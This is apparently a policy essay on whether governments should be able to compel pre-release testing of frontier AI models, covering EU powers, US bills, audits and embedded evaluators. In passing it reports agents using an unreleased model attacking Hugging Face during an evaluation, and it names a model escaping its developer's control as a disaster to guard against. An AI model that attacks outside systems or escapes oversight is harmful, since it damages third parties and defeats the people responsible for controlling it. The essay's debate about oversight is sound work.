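The episode is a poor model for holding back a release. Officials acted after the launch, which caused far more disruption than a delay beforehand would have. They published no standard that the model had failed, so a lab in Anthropic's position could not know what to fix. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the June order, by giving officials a role in choosing trusted partners, could let the government punish companies it was in conflict with. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the letter, but by giving no reasons, the government invited suspicion that it did.

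### Audits in the states and in the White House accord

Some American states have their own rules for labs. Illinois, for example, requires audits under a law known as SB 315. An auditor typically checks whether a lab has followed its own safety plan and whether its records support its claims, while a government tester tries to find out what the model can do. The auditor can do much of this work without prompting the model. A lab with an undemanding plan might therefore pass an audit and release a dangerous model, and a careful lab might fail because it kept bad records. Auditors can also examine things that testers cannot see through an API, such as who can copy the weights or whether managers overruled the safety staff.

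On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also relies on auditors. Each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord gives the government no more access to models than the labs had already agreed to, and companies ordinarily hire their own external auditors.

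Congress may limit what the states can require. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the bill for six-monthly assessments by licensed organisations, would have barred new state rules on outside audits. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

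### The European Union's powers begin at the market

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of these laws that lets officials demand a frontier model for testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It may ask for documents. If they are not enough, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

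The Act does not give officials a general right to test a model before release. It applies to companies that place models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The lab must evaluate its own model before launch, while the Commission's power to evaluate is better suited to a model already available. A lab must also notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold for the strictest duties. This can happen before release, so officials may know a model is coming without being able to try it.

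If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures work reasonably well for a model that runs on the lab's own computers, but would often come too late for one whose weights have been published.

### What Congress might require

Several American bills would go beyond the June order. The most direct is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Labs would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with the option of 30 more, to check whether the model could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A lab would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations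 before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The AI Kill Switch Act concerns models already in use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured tests. In July, agents using an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, would probably not have applied to it.

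Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a separate set of principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

Anthropic has written its own draft bill, which would set a much higher bar for government action. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable in the near future, one that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*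 (2026). Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable after the Fable 5 episode. However, a tester can usually show that a model has a dangerous skill, but not that somebody will soon use it to cause a disaster of that size, so a court might reject the case until the harm was close.

None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll which found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Trump remains President and can veto bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) therefore treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

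### Should testing be compulsory?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after the Bletchley summit, argued that Parliament should let UK AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block releases that appeared too unsafe. It compared AI with medicines, where a regulator decides what evidence a company must produce and whether the product can go on sale. UK AISI could do neither. The paper somewhat overstated what the labs had promised in 2023, but the later record supports its main complaint. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI had no legal power to demand it.

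Compulsory testing would also spread the burden more evenly among labs. Under a voluntary system, a lab that submits its model accepts delay and possible embarrassment, while a rival that declines avoids both. OpenAI called in June for mandatory tests by the American centre, and in September it asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI may also have a commercial motive, since The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. A law could reduce these effects by exempting models well behind the frontier.

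Opponents can point out that the tests are too immature to decide whether a product may be sold. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own research partly supports them. It found that labs can train models to do well on known tests, and that small changes to a product can invalidate earlier test results. It also argued that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from the setting in which people use it. AISI also says that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

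This is a strong objection to a law that requires a model to pass a test before release. It is a weaker objection to compulsory access, since officials can examine a model without certifying it. It also doesn't rule out letting officials stop a release only when they have found a danger, since tests are much better at confirming dangers than at ruling them out. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew a similar conclusion in a later report. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, the report called the field new and developing but still suggested that regulators might block unsafe releases.

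Delay is a more practical worry. A month's wait matters to a lab that releases several models a year, and it also holds up defenders who could use a new model to find flaws in their own networks. The American AI Security Act lets a lab go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects labs from slow officials, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined, so funding matters as much as the deadline. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators cost more than £100 million a year to run, over ten times the American centre's budget, and suggested a levy on the industry.

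If testing were compulsory, labs might also give testers less help. Labs have given UK AISI models with the safeguards removed and access to technical staff, partly because the institute cannot use what it learns to punish them. A lab facing a regulator might deal with it through lawyers and supply only what the law required. The Commons committee proposes keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI. This would help, though labs would know that the institute's evidence could reach the regulator. A law could also specify the access that testers need, including access to a helpful-only version of the model, so that they depended less on labs' goodwill. British officials did not know enough to write such a list in 2023, but UK AISI now knows enough after three years of testing.

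The hardest objection to a British law is that Britain has little power over foreign companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of selling in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. A large American lab would probably not want to lose that market, but it could delay its British launch, and someone abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital. The American government could also forbid a lab to hand over a model that British law required it to submit, and a company based in California would probably obey the American government. British legislation would be most useful when the American government was indifferent or friendly. It could do little in a dispute like the one of September 2026 unless the two governments had an agreement.

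This objection hardly applies to the United States, because most frontier labs are American. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, and it supports requiring labs to submit models for tests in those areas more than it supports requiring a licence for every release.

### Evaluators inside the labs

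On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a step between voluntary and compulsory testing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for labs to embed evaluators from outside organisations and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and see how a lab uses it internally, instead of receiving a nearly finished version a week before launch. The Commons committee lists internal use as one of the gaps, and the Hugging Face attack showed that an unreleased model can do harm. But evaluators who work beside a lab's staff every day may come to share their assumptions and be reluctant to recommend a delay that would spoil their colleagues' work.

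Much depends on who chooses the outside evaluators. If Anthropic selects its own and can replace them, the arrangement is lab-arranged testing with better access, and it repeats the main weakness of the GPT-4 tests. If a government assigns them, they could report bad results and keep their posts, but they would be exposed to political pressure instead. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Registration would exclude unqualified evaluators, but if labs could pick anyone on the register, evaluators would still have a commercial reason to please the labs. Officials could avoid this by assigning evaluators to labs and paying the evaluators from an industry levy.

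The draft bill contains one safeguard that would help whoever made the choice. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement and had no such duty to any government.
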